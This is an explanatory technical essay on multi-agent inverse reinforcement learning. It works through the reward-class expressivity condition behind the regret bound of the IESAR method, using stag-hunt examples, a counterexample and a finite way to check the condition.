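# What the Reward Class Must Contain in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning

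## Learning rewards from behaviour in games

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead looks for a reward function that explains the recorded behaviour. Multi-agent IRL does this for several players at once, each with its own reward and each reacting to the others.

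The usual setting for a single agent is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent sees a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return $R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward under the reward function $R$, where a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. An IRL method is given the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but not the reward function. It is also given demonstrations from an "expert", which means whoever supplies the behaviour, skilled or not.

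*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early application in which researchers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips, improved route quality by 16 to 24% (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

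### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero and is therefore optimal, so the zero reward explains any demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this kind of problem, in which a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, degeneracy.

Excluding the zero reward does little to narrow down the true reward. For any reward $R(s,a)$ and any function $h$ of the state, we can add $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-h(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. The optimal policies therefore stay the same, and no amount of further data from the same environment can distinguish the two rewards. However, Rawat and Rust point out that two rewards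 that fit equally well in one environment may predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change.

An IRL method therefore needs more than data, including a reward class, which is the family of functions it searches. The class might contain all weighted sums of a few known features, $R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, so that learning a driver's reward means learning how much weight the driver puts on travel time, distance and hills. Or it might contain every function that a neural network of a given shape can represent. The choice of class determines in advance which motives the method can consider. If no feature records scenery, for example, no set of weights can represent a driver's preference for it.

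The class alone doesn't remove the ambiguity. For example, the weighted sums include the zero reward, at $w = 0$. So methods add a rule for choosing within the class. Ng and Russell's heuristics favour the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Maximum-entropy methods choose the most random policy among those whose expected feature totals equal the expert's.

### Games, equilibria and regret

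In a normal-form game all players act once, at the same time, and there is no state. Each player $i$ has a set of actions and a utility function $u_i$, which gives its payoff for every combination of everyone's actions. The stag hunt is a standard example. Two hunters each choose to go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which one can catch alone. Hunter 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

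| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter 1: Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Player $i$ may randomise by using a mixed strategy $\pi_i$, which assigns a probability to each of its actions. Its expected payoff when the other players use the strategies $\pi_{-i}$ is $u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$. A joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The stag hunt has three equilibria. In one, both hunters go for stag, in another, both go for hare, and in the third, each goes for stag with probability 2/3.

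Regret measures how far a joint strategy $\pi$ is from equilibrium. It is the most that any player could gain by changing only its own strategy:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi; u) = \max_i \Big[ \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \Big].$$

If both hunters toss a fair coin, each expects 2.25. Either could get 2.5 by always going for hare, so the regret is 0.25. Regret is never negative, it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and a joint strategy with regret at most $\varepsilon$ is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

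The zero reward is just as much of a problem in games. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, note that if all payoffs are zero then every joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so anyone inferring payoffs has to restrict the payoff functions somehow. Behaviour doesn't fully determine non-trivial payoffs either. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that when two hunters both go for stag, the data imply only that each does at least as well with stag as with hare while the other goes for stag. The other payoffs in the table could be anything.

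Farina, in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, presents the Markov game as Shapley's generalisation of the MDP to several agents. The game runs over many steps, and the players' joint actions affect both the payoffs and the next state. A normal-form game is the special case with one step and no state.

### One utility function, several rewards

Single-agent IRL expects a reward that depends on one agent's action, and hunter 1's payoff depends on two. Averaging over the other hunter's strategy closes the gap. For any strategies $\pi_{-i}$ of the other players, the induced reward of player $i$ is

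$$R^{\pi_{-i}}(a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}} \big[ u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \big].$$

If hunter 2 goes for stag with probability 0.9, then stag is worth $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 0 = 3.6$ to hunter 1, and hare is worth $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.9$. If hunter 2 instead chooses between them with equal probability, stag is worth 2 and hare 2.5. Hunter 1's utility function is the same in both cases, but the single-player reward changes enough to reverse which action is better.

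If hunter 2 goes for stag with probability $q$, the induced reward is $4q$ for stag and $2 + q$ for hare. As $q$ runs from 0 to 1, the pair (stag, hare) moves along a straight line from (0, 2) to (4, 3). One utility function therefore produces a whole segment of single-player rewards, and hunter 1's behaviour with a single partner is evidence about only one point on it.

The same averaging works state by state in a Markov game. Fixing the other players' strategies leaves player $i$ with an ordinary MDP, called the induced MDP. Unlike in a normal-form game, the others' strategies also affect the transition probabilities.

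### One single-agent problem per player

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this observation and named it the inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction, or IESAR. The input is a set of demonstrations from a joint strategy $\pi^E$, typically an equilibrium. The procedure is short:

1. In a Markov game, first estimate each player's policy from the demonstrations, for instance by training a model to predict its actions. The next step needs these policies to simulate the other players.
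2. For each player $i$, hold the others at their observed strategies $\pi^E_{-i}$ and run a single-agent IRL method on player $i$'s behaviour. Call the result $\hat R_i$.
3. Return the collection $\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_N$.

Suppose two hunters always go for stag. With hunter 2 fixed at stag, hunter 1 faces a one-step choice between stag and hare, and always picks stag. A single-agent method might return a reward of 1 for stag and 0 for hare, and the same for hunter 2 by symmetry. Neither learned reward can depend on what the other hunter does, because the other hunter's action was not a variable in either problem.

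Much of IESAR's appeal is that it doesn't have to solve a game for an equilibrium. The standard approach to multi-agent IRL guesses the players' rewards, solves the resulting game for an equilibrium, compares that equilibrium with the observed play, and adjusts the guess. Solving games with many players can take a lot of computation, and the comparison can be misleading when a game has several equilibria. If such a method is given the true stag-hunt payoffs but its solver returns (Hare, Hare), the correct payoffs will look wrong when the observed hunters chase stag. Some earlier methods avoided this problem by assuming that the game has only one equilibrium. IESAR doesn't need that assumption because it solves only single-agent problems, where all optimal policies have the same return, so ties between them don't affect the comparison.

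Freihaut and Ramponi nonetheless object that the approach "does not address equilibrium multiplicity" and lacks an analysis of how much data it needs. Both points are correct. The method runs when the true game has many equilibria, but the rewards it learns may not preserve them. With learned rewards of 1 for stag and 0 for hare, stag is the better action whatever the other hunter does, so (Hare, Hare) is no longer an equilibrium. Goktas and colleagues, who developed polynomial-time algorithms for a wide range of games with parameterised payoffs, also list IESAR among the methods without a polynomial-time guarantee.

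Recent papers still average over the other agents. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, learn for each agent a value function averaged over the other agents' policies, and connect it to single-agent IRL in the MDP that those policies induce. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, study recordings of animals foraging together. They average over each animal's expectations about the others, which they assume match the others' recorded behaviour. They are also unusually explicit that their reward class contains only rewards that depend on the state an agent arrives in. Because having several agents compounds the usual ambiguity, they look for a representative member of that class and do not claim to have found the true reward.

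### What counts as success

Since the true reward is out of reach in general, a guarantee for IRL has to be about behaviour. The one that Fu and colleagues require of their single-agent method is utility matching. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the reward class, $\pi^E$ the expert's policy and $\hat R$ the learned reward. The method is $\varepsilon$-utility matching if every policy $\pi$ that is optimal for $\hat R$ satisfies

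$$\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \big| R(\pi) - R(\pi^E) \big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Under every reward in the class, an agent that optimises the learned reward achieves a return within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. The true reward is unknown, but the bound holds for it if it belongs to the class.

This rules out the zero reward in most cases. With hunter 2 fixed at stag, hunter 1's induced reward is 4 for stag and 3 for hare. Always going for hare is optimal under a learned reward of zero, but it earns 3 where the expert earns 4. If the class contains that induced reward, the zero reward therefore fails for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. If the class contained only constant rewards, which give both actions the same number, every policy would match the expert exactly, and the guarantee would be true but worthless. The reward class therefore determines both which rewards the method searches and how its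 result is judged.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, a policy's return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the policy's expected discounted feature totals. If those totals are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's in Euclidean distance, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every $w$ of length at most 1. Matching feature totals is therefore a simple way to get utility matching for these rewards. Maximum-entropy methods can also match how often each state and action occurs, which gives utility matching over broader reward classes.

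When utility matching is applied to each player in turn, the observed joint strategy is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the learned rewards, as Fu and colleagues prove for all Markov games. This follows because player $i$'s learned reward $\hat R_i$ is itself in the class, so the expert's policy must earn within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under $\hat R_i$. The guarantee is weak, because any joint strategy is also an equilibrium of all-zero rewards. It would be more useful to know whether players who optimise the learned rewards would be near equilibrium under the real payoffs.

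Strong rationality is the condition that answers it. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018), in *Computational Rationalization*, define it for predicted behaviour in normal-form games: since nobody knows the players' true utilities, the prediction must have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every utility function linear in known features. Fu and colleagues allow some error. Write $\mathcal{U}$ for the family of utility functions under consideration and $\hat\pi$ for the learned joint strategy. Then $\hat\pi$ is $\varepsilon$-strongly rational if

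$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi; u) \le \mathrm{Reg}(\pi^E; u) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } u = (u_1, \dots, u_N) \text{ with each } u_i \in \mathcal{U}.$$

Fu and colleagues print the subtraction inside regret in the reverse order from the one used here, which makes regret zero or negative. Read literally, their maximum over players would then pick out the player with the least to gain. The definition needs the non-negative form, which Waugh and colleagues use.

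A strategy can be an equilibrium of the true game and still fail strong rationality. If the experts play (Stag, Stag) and the learned strategy is (Hare, Hare), both have zero regret under the payoffs in the table. But suppose $\mathcal{U}$ contains a utility function that gives a hunter 1 for going after stag and 0 otherwise, whatever the other does. Under it the experts still have zero regret, while each learned hunter could gain 1 by switching, so (Hare, Hare) fails for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. When a learned strategy is strongly rational and the true utilities lie in $\mathcal{U}$, its regret under them is at most $\delta + \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the experts' regret.

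Utility matching alone doesn't ensure this. It compares returns under rewards that depend on one player's action, with everyone else held at their observed strategies, but the learned players play against each other. If hunter 2's learned strategy differs even slightly from the one in the demonstrations, hunter 1's induced reward shifts along the segment from (0, 2) to (4, 3), and the assumptions so far don't guarantee that the new point is in the reward class. For normal-form games, Fu and colleagues solve this problem by assuming that the class contains every induced reward that the utility functions and the other players' strategies can produce.

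## What the guarantee assumes, and where the proof uses it

Fu and colleagues present the assumption as one about the expressivity of the reward class. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the family of utility functions under consideration, and let $\Pi_{-i}$ be the set of all strategies that the players other than $i$ could use. For a normal-form game, the expressivity condition is

$$\mathcal{R} \supseteq \Big\{ R : R(a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[u(a_i, a_{-i})\big] \ \text{for some } u \in \mathcal{U} \text{ and some } \pi_{-i} \in \Pi_{-i} \Big\}.$$

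For any utility function in the family and any behaviour by the other players, averaging the utility over that behaviour gives a function of player $i$'s action alone. The reward class must contain every such function.

Fu and colleagues write "for all" where the formula above has "some". Taken literally, their set would hold only rewards that are the same for every utility function and against all opponents. Hardly any rewards are, so almost every reward class would meet the requirement. The proof needs the larger set because it changes the opponents from one step to the next.

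In the stag hunt, the condition requires the reward class to contain the whole segment from (0, 2) to (4, 3), including the reward hunter 1 would face with a partner who never goes for stag, a case nobody observed. Each additional utility function in $\mathcal{U}$ adds another segment.

The functions in both families must also be bounded. If the class contained a reward and all its multiples, a large enough multiple would push any difference between the learned policy's return and the expert's under that reward past any $\varepsilon$, so only an exact match would count as utility matching.

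Single-agent IRL has a milder version of the same requirement, because $\mathcal{R}$ only has to contain one true reward, whereas in a game every change in the opponents' behaviour produces a new one. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the reward used to evaluate the learner lies in $\mathcal{R}$, the learner's shortfall is at most the largest difference in return between learner and expert under any reward in $\mathcal{R}$. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) covers the limiting case, where the learner matches the expert on every function that could matter and the shortfall is zero whatever the unknown reward.

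### The guarantee that doesn't need the condition

The earlier result, Theorem 4.1 of Fu and colleagues, shows that the observed play is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the learned rewards. Its proof requires only that the class contain each player's learned reward $\hat R_i$, which it always does because the method chooses $\hat R_i$ from the class.

The argument never uses the family $\mathcal{U}$, so the theorem would hold even if the players' real payoffs were far outside the class. The opponents also stay fixed at their observed strategies throughout, so the proof doesn't need to account for changes in their play. This is why the result extends to all Markov games.

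But Theorem 4.1 covers only the experts' strategies, evaluated under the rewards that the method learned. The game with those rewards may well have other equilibria, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### The guarantee that does

Theorem 4.2 is about the learned players, judged by the utility functions in $\mathcal{U}$. Let each $\hat\pi_i$ be an optimal policy for $\hat R_i$. If the game is a normal-form game and the expressivity condition holds, then

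$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi; u) \le \mathrm{Reg}(\pi^E; u) + 2N\varepsilon \quad \text{for all } u = (u_1, \dots, u_N) \text{ with each } u_i \in \mathcal{U},$$

where $N$ is the number of players. In the terms defined earlier, the learned joint strategy is $2N\varepsilon$-strongly rational. The restriction to normal-form games is there because players in a Markov game can usually influence each other's transition probabilities.

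Corollary 4.2.1 applies this to the true utilities, provided that they lie in $\mathcal{U}$. If the experts' play is a $\delta$-equilibrium under the true utilities, the learned play is a $(2N\varepsilon + \delta)$-equilibrium under them. Of the three results, only this one depends on whether the experts were near equilibrium. Theorem 4.2 compares two regrets, so it holds even if the experts play badly.

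Waugh and colleagues had already proved the version of the corollary with no matching error, in which the experts' $\delta$ carries over to the prediction unchanged. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, later added the error terms in the same way for a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends actions to a group of agents. If an agent can gain at most $\delta_1$ by disobeying the experts' recommendations, and the learned recommendations have at most $\delta_2$ more regret, then no agent can gain more than $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ by disobeying the learned ones.

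Requiring low regret under every utility function in $\mathcal{U}$ is reasonable even though only one set of utilities is real. Waugh and colleagues prove that if a prediction fails strong rationality, rational players would prefer the observed behaviour to the predicted behaviour under some utility function in $\mathcal{U}$. Someone who doesn't know the true utilities can't rule that function out.

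The factor of $N$ makes the bound weaker as the number of agents grows. For two hunters with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and experts in exact equilibrium, neither learned hunter can gain more than 0.2 by switching. For 100 drivers with the same $\varepsilon$, the bound is 10. If each driver's payoff lies between 0 and 1, no driver could gain more than 1 anyway, so the bound is uninformative. With payoffs in that range, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2N)$.

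### Replacing one player at a time

The proof needs utility matching for each player $j$ to hold against opponents other than the observed ones. In a normal-form game this is possible because player $j$'s problem is a single choice, and the return of a strategy is just the average of $R(a)$ over the actions it picks. Utility matching then becomes

$$\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \Big| \sum_{a} \big(\hat\pi_j(a) - \pi^E_j(a)\big)\, R(a) \Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

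The opponents' strategies affect this inequality only by determining the numbers $R(a)$. As Fu and colleagues put it, we can treat those strategies as a parameter of the reward function. If the opponents change, $R$ changes, and the bound still applies as long as the new $R$ is in the class, which the expressivity condition is meant to ensure.

Now fix any utility functions $u$ and let $i$ be the player with the most regret under the learned strategies. The experts' regret is at least player $i$'s regret under the expert strategies, so

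$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi; u) - \mathrm{Reg}(\pi^E; u) \le \underbrace{u_i(\pi^E) - u_i(\hat\pi)}_{\text{payoff term}} + \underbrace{\max_{\pi'} u_i(\pi', \hat\pi_{-i}) - \max_{\pi'} u_i(\pi', \pi^E_{-i})}_{\text{deviation term}}.$$

The payoff term is the amount player $i$ loses when everyone switches from expert to learned strategies. The deviation term is the change in what player $i$ could earn by playing a best response.

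To bound the payoff term, start with all the learned strategies and replace them by the experts' one at a time. With three players the sequence is

$$u_i(\hat\pi_1, \hat\pi_2, \hat\pi_3) \to u_i(\pi^E_1, \hat\pi_2, \hat\pi_3) \to u_i(\pi^E_1, \pi^E_2, \hat\pi_3) \to u_i(\pi^E_1, \pi^E_2, \pi^E_3).$$

At each arrow, only one player, $j$, changes strategy. Averaging $u_i$ over the other players' current strategies, some learned and some expert, leaves a function of $a_j$. If this function is in the reward class, as the expressivity condition requires, utility matching for player $j$ limits the change in expected $u_i$ to $\varepsilon$. The proof uses the condition once at each of the $N$ arrows, so the payoff term is at most $N\varepsilon$.

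To bound the deviation term, it is enough to fix player $i$'s strategy at an arbitrary $\pi'$ and bound the change when the other $N-1$ players switch, because two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference between the two functions at the same point. The proof switches these players one at a time, applies the condition each time, and gets a bound of $(N-1)\varepsilon$. Since $\pi'$ may include actions that neither the expert nor the learned player ever takes, the class needs to cover payoffs in situations that neither would produce.

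The total is $(2N-1)\varepsilon$, which Fu and colleagues round up to $2N\varepsilon$. The proof uses only the match in returns, not the optimality of $\hat\pi_j$ for the learned reward, so it also covers the slightly imperfect policies that real training tends to produce.

We can follow the steps in the stag hunt. Suppose the experts always go for stag, and imperfect training leaves each learned hunter going for stag with probability 0.95. Hunter 1's expected payoff changes as follows:

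| Replacement | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff term: hunter 1 switches to the expert strategy | 3.7575 | 3.8 | 0.0425 |
| Payoff term: hunter 2 switches to the expert strategy | 3.8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Deviation term: hunter 2 switches, with hunter 1 always going for stag | 3.8 | 4 | 0.2 |

The changes add up to 0.4425, but the learned hunters' regret is 0.0425. Stag is the best response to both versions of hunter 2, so hunter 2's lapses lower both hunter 1's payoff and the best payoff it could get by 0.2, and these changes cancel in the regret. The proof instead adds their absolute values, which makes the bound quite pessimistic, at least in this game.

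### Other players' payoffs

Two of the three rows in that table involve the effect of a change in hunter 2's strategy on hunter 1's payoff. To limit this effect to $\varepsilon$, the proof applies utility matching to hunter 2. Hunter 2's reward class must therefore contain hunter 1's payoff, written as a function of hunter 2's action.

This is easy to miss, because a reward class for hunter 2 sounds like a list of things hunter 2 might want. Hunter 2's own induced rewards can be completely different from hunter 1's expected rewards as functions of hunter 2's action. Written as pairs (stag, hare), hunter 2's induced rewards form the segment from (0, 2) to (4, 3), just as hunter 1's do. If hunter 1 goes for stag with probability $r$, hunter 1 expects $3 + r$ when hunter 2 goes for stag and $2 - 2r$ when hunter 2 goes for hare. As $r$ varies from 0 to 1, these pairs form the segment from (3,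 2) to (4, 0), which has no point in common with the first segment.

If hunter 2's class contained only hunter 2's own induced rewards, the learned strategy would appear to match the expert's to within 0.1. The worst case is the reward (0, 2), where a 5% chance of going for hare changes the return by $0.05 \times 2$. But hunter 1's payoff changes by 0.2, twice the bound the proof would use for that step. With both segments in the class, the matching error is 0.2 and every step of the proof holds.

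The same is true in any game. Of the $2N - 1$ replacements in the proof, one changes the strategy of the player whose payoff is being considered. The other $2N - 2$ work only if one player's reward class contains another player's payoff.

In the stag hunt the theorem's conclusion survives anyway, since the regret is so small. It doesn't always. The following game, which needs nothing beyond the definitions, has a player who doesn't care what happens. Player 1 chooses A or B and gets 0 whatever anyone does. Player 2 chooses L or R and wants to match player 1, L with A and R with B:

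| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The experts play (A, L). Neither can gain by switching, so their regret is 0.

Let player 1's reward class contain only constant functions, including zero. Player 1's induced reward is zero against every strategy of player 2, so the class contains all of player 1's induced rewards. Let player 2's class contain every function of L and R with values between 0 and 1, which includes all of player 2's induced rewards.

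For player 1, IESAR returns a constant reward, under which A and B are both optimal. A and B earn the same under every reward in the class, so the match is perfect, with $\varepsilon = 0$. For player 2, with player 1 held at A, IESAR can return a reward of 1 for L and 0 for R. The only optimal policy is then L, which the expert plays, so again $\varepsilon = 0$.

The learned players may therefore end up at (B, L). There player 2 gets 0 and could get 1 by switching to R, so the regret is 1. The bound in Theorem 4.2 would be $2N\varepsilon = 0$. If we replace player 2's payoff of 1 with 1,000, the regret becomes 1,000, and $\varepsilon$ is still 0 as long as player 2's class covers the larger payoffs. So no constant in place of $2N$ would make the bound hold here.

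The step that fails replaces player 1's B with A in player 2's payoff. This changes that payoff from 0 to 1, but player 1's reward class contains only constants, which assign A and B the same reward. Theorem 4.1 still holds. As it guarantees, the observed play (A, L) is an exact equilibrium of the learned rewards, and (B, L) is another.

The condition of Fu and colleagues can be read in two ways, and only one rules out this example. In words, they require a class "inclusive of rewards in all possible induced MDPs". They define the reward in player 1's induced MDP as player 1's reward, which is always zero here, so the class of constants meets this requirement. Their formula instead takes averages of every $U$ in $\mathcal{U}$, which they describe as the set of utility functions in the game. If $\mathcal{U}$ includes both players' utility functions, and player 1's class must contain the averages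 of both, then the class of constants fails and the example is ruled out. The proof needs this reading. The difference is hard to see because they use one symbol for every player's reward class, and the same symbol for functions of one action and functions of everyone's actions.

It is safer to give each player $j$ a separate class $\mathcal{R}_j$ and a separate family of possible utility functions $\mathcal{U}_j$. Then the condition that the proof uses is

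$$\Big( a_j \mapsto \mathbb{E}_{a_{-j} \sim \pi_{-j}}\big[u_k(a_j, a_{-j})\big] \Big) \in \mathcal{R}_j \quad \text{for all players } j \text{ and } k, \text{ all } u_k \in \mathcal{U}_k \text{ and all } \pi_{-j} \in \Pi_{-j}.$$

The case $k = j$ covers a player's own payoffs, and the example violates the cases $k \ne j$. The assumption as written is stronger than the proof needs. It can be weakened, but no weakening can drop the other players' payoffs altogether in a general game.

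With the fuller condition, player 1's class has to contain player 2's payoff as a function of player 1's action. When player 2 plays L, that payoff is 1 for A and 0 for B. Under this reward, B falls short of the expert by 1, so a method that returns a constant for player 1 is no longer utility matching for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. To achieve $\varepsilon = 0$, the method has to return a reward that makes A strictly better than B. No reward can meet this requirement in this form if the expert mixes the two. Player 1's true reward, which is zero, is now a wrong answer. The learned player 1 preserves player 2's payoff, but only because the method has given it a preference that the real player 1 doesn't have.

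A similar problem could easily arise in traffic if a driver has two equally fast routes to work and one crosses a narrow bridge that a second driver depends on. In the recordings, the first driver always avoids the bridge. A reward class built from travel time alone fits these recordings perfectly, but it rates both routes equally. If the learned driver then takes the bridge, the second driver may want to change routes. To meet the condition, the first driver's class needs a feature for crossing the bridge, even if the first driver doesn't care about crossing it.

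### When own payoffs are enough

In some games, a class that contains each player's own induced rewards is enough to bound regret under the true payoffs, because those rewards also account for the other players' payoffs. If all players share one utility function, then player $i$'s payoff as a function of player $j$'s action is also player $j$'s payoff, so $j$'s class already has to contain it. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's payoff is the other's with the sign reversed, and the sign makes no difference because utility matching takes an absolute value. The stag hunt shows that this doesn't hold for every symmetric game.

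*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar replacement argument for two-player zero-sum Markov games. It splits the distance from equilibrium into an error from player 1's learned strategy and an error from player 2's, and in each case holds the opponent at a best response to the learned strategy. Such a game has only one value function, so there is no need to choose whose payoff to use.

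Other methods avoid the problem by looking at joint behaviour. Waugh and colleagues choose a joint probability distribution over the players' actions and require every possible gain from switching to be a weighted average of the gains available to the experts. If the payoffs in the table are the only utility feature, the experts' possible gains in the game with the indifferent player are 0 and −1. At (B, L), player 2 could gain 1 by switching. No weighted average of 0 and −1 equals 1, so the constraints exclude (B, L).

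Working with joint behaviour can take a lot of computation, though. Twenty players with two actions each have 1,048,576 joint actions, whereas IESAR would solve twenty problems with two actions each. Waugh and colleagues point out that some games have a compact structure that keeps the computation manageable, but in general the computation per step in their method grows with the number of joint actions. IESAR avoids this by treating the players separately, so the expressivity condition has to make up for the lost information about how they affect each other.

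Tang and colleagues split regret nearly as the proof above does, into the experts' regret, a payoff difference when everyone obeys the mediator, and a payoff difference when one agent deviates. Their IRL method learns the joint policy, and its reward functions take the state and all the agents' actions as input. For their regret bound, they assume that the class contains every such function with values between −1 and 1, so it already includes Player 2's payoff. They warn that with a smaller class, learned agents could earn almost as much as the experts and still have a large regret.

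A guarantee is also possible without a reward class. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) studies behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict each player's actions directly. For each player, the paper sums the absolute differences between the learned and expert probabilities of each action, then averages this sum over the states that the experts visit. The error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is the largest of these averages across players. If each expert's strategy is a best response to anything the others might do, the learned players' regret is at most $2n\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $n$ is the number of players. The proof also adds and subtracts the experts' payoffs. With $\gamma = 0$ the bound becomes $2n\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}$, the same form as in Theorem 4.2.

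In a normal-form game with payoffs between −1 and 1, we can drop the assumption about best responses. If the reward class contains every function with values in that range, the largest difference in return between two strategies equals the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. Theorem 4.2 then applies with $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}$. This error counts any departure from the expert's behaviour, no matter which player it affects. Playing B where the expert plays A gives an error of 2, the largest possible, even though player 1 earns the same either way.

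## How to check the condition for a given game

Even in the stag hunt, hunter 2 has infinitely many mixed strategies, so we can't check the expressivity condition one strategy at a time. A finite calculation is enough because the proof of Theorem 4.2 needs a bound on how much each player's expected payoff changes when player $j$ switches between the expert strategy and the learned one while the other players' strategies stay fixed. The proof doesn't need the class to contain every induced reward.

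For a function $f$ of player $j$'s action, write the size of that change as

$$D_j(f) = \Big| \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi_j}[f(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^E_j}[f(a)] \Big|.$$

In a normal-form game, utility matching means that $D_j(f) \le \varepsilon$ for every $f$ in player $j$'s reward class $\mathcal{R}_j$. We want to know which other functions then have a small $D_j$. Each answer below follows from the definitions in a line or two.

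### Pure strategies are enough

A pure strategy always picks the same action. If the other players mix, the payoff of player $k$ as a function of player $j$'s action is a weighted average of the payoffs for their pure strategies:

$$r(a_j) = \sum_{a_{-j}} \pi_{-j}(a_{-j})\, u_k(a_j, a_{-j}).$$

Expectations are linear, so $D_j(r)$ is at most the same weighted average of the changes $D_j(u_k(\cdot, a_{-j}))$. If each of these changes is at most $\varepsilon$, so is their average. Checking every combination of the other players' pure strategies is therefore enough.

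In the stag hunt, this replaces each segment with its two endpoints. Each hunter's class must contain (0, 2) and (4, 3) for the hunter's own payoff, and (3, 2) and (4, 0) for the other hunter's. Each pair again gives the values for stag and hare, in that order.

This is a known fact in probability theory about integral probability metrics. Such a metric measures the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in expectation over a class of functions, which is the quantity that utility matching limits here. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) list several well-known distances of this form in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, including total variation, which comes from the class of all functions with values between −1 and 1. Müller (1997) shows in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions* that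 the metric stays the same if we replace the class by its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members. He also proves a version for averages over infinitely many functions, which covers opponents who mix over a continuous range of bids or prices.

The finite list can still be very long. If 20 drivers choose between two roads, then for each driver, the other 19 have 524,288 combinations of pure strategies, and 20 payoff functions give more than 10 million functions for the driver's class. Most of them may be duplicates. If all the drivers have the same payoff function, and it depends only on the road a driver takes and the number of cars on it, the list shrinks to 58 functions. A driver's own payoff depends on how many of the other 19 take the first road, which gives 20 functions. Another driver's payoff depends on which road that driver takes and how many of the remaining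 18 take it too, which gives 38.

We can also shorten the list for a player's own payoff. The proof replaces learned strategies with expert strategies one player at a time, in any order. When bounding player $i$'s loss, we can switch player $i$ last, so that the others are already using their expert strategies. Player $i$'s own payoff then only needs checking against the observed strategies $\pi^E_{-i}$. The payoffs of other players still need the full list, because player $i$ can deviate to any action in the proof.

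### Constants and weighted sums

Adding a constant to a function raises its expectation by the same amount under both strategies, so $D_j$ doesn't change. Now suppose a payoff is a constant plus a weighted sum of functions $f_1, \dots, f_M$ in the class:

$$r = c + \sum_m w_m f_m, \qquad W = \sum_m |w_m|.$$

By the triangle inequality, $D_j(r) \le \sum_m |w_m|\, D_j(f_m) \le W\varepsilon$. The learner matches $r$ to within $W\varepsilon$, even if $r$ is not in the class. When several weighted sums give the same $r$, we can use the one with the smallest $W$.

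Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, prove the same inequality for generative adversarial networks, where one neural network produces artificial samples and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. The algebra is identical, with discriminators in place of reward functions and samples in place of actions.

For a player with two actions, every function is a constant plus a multiple of $s = (1, 0)$, which is 1 for stag and 0 for hare. The stag hunt's four functions are

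$$(0,2) = 2 - 2s, \quad (4,3) = 3 + s, \quad (3,2) = 2 + s, \quad (4,0) = 4s.$$

So a class containing only $s$ is enough, with $W = 4$. In the earlier example with 5% lapses, the error on $s$ is 0.05, so no payoff can change by more than $4 \times 0.05 = 0.2$, which matches the largest change in that example.

One non-constant function per player is also enough whenever every player has two actions, although $W$ may be large. The game with the indifferent player went wrong because player 1's class had no non-constant function.

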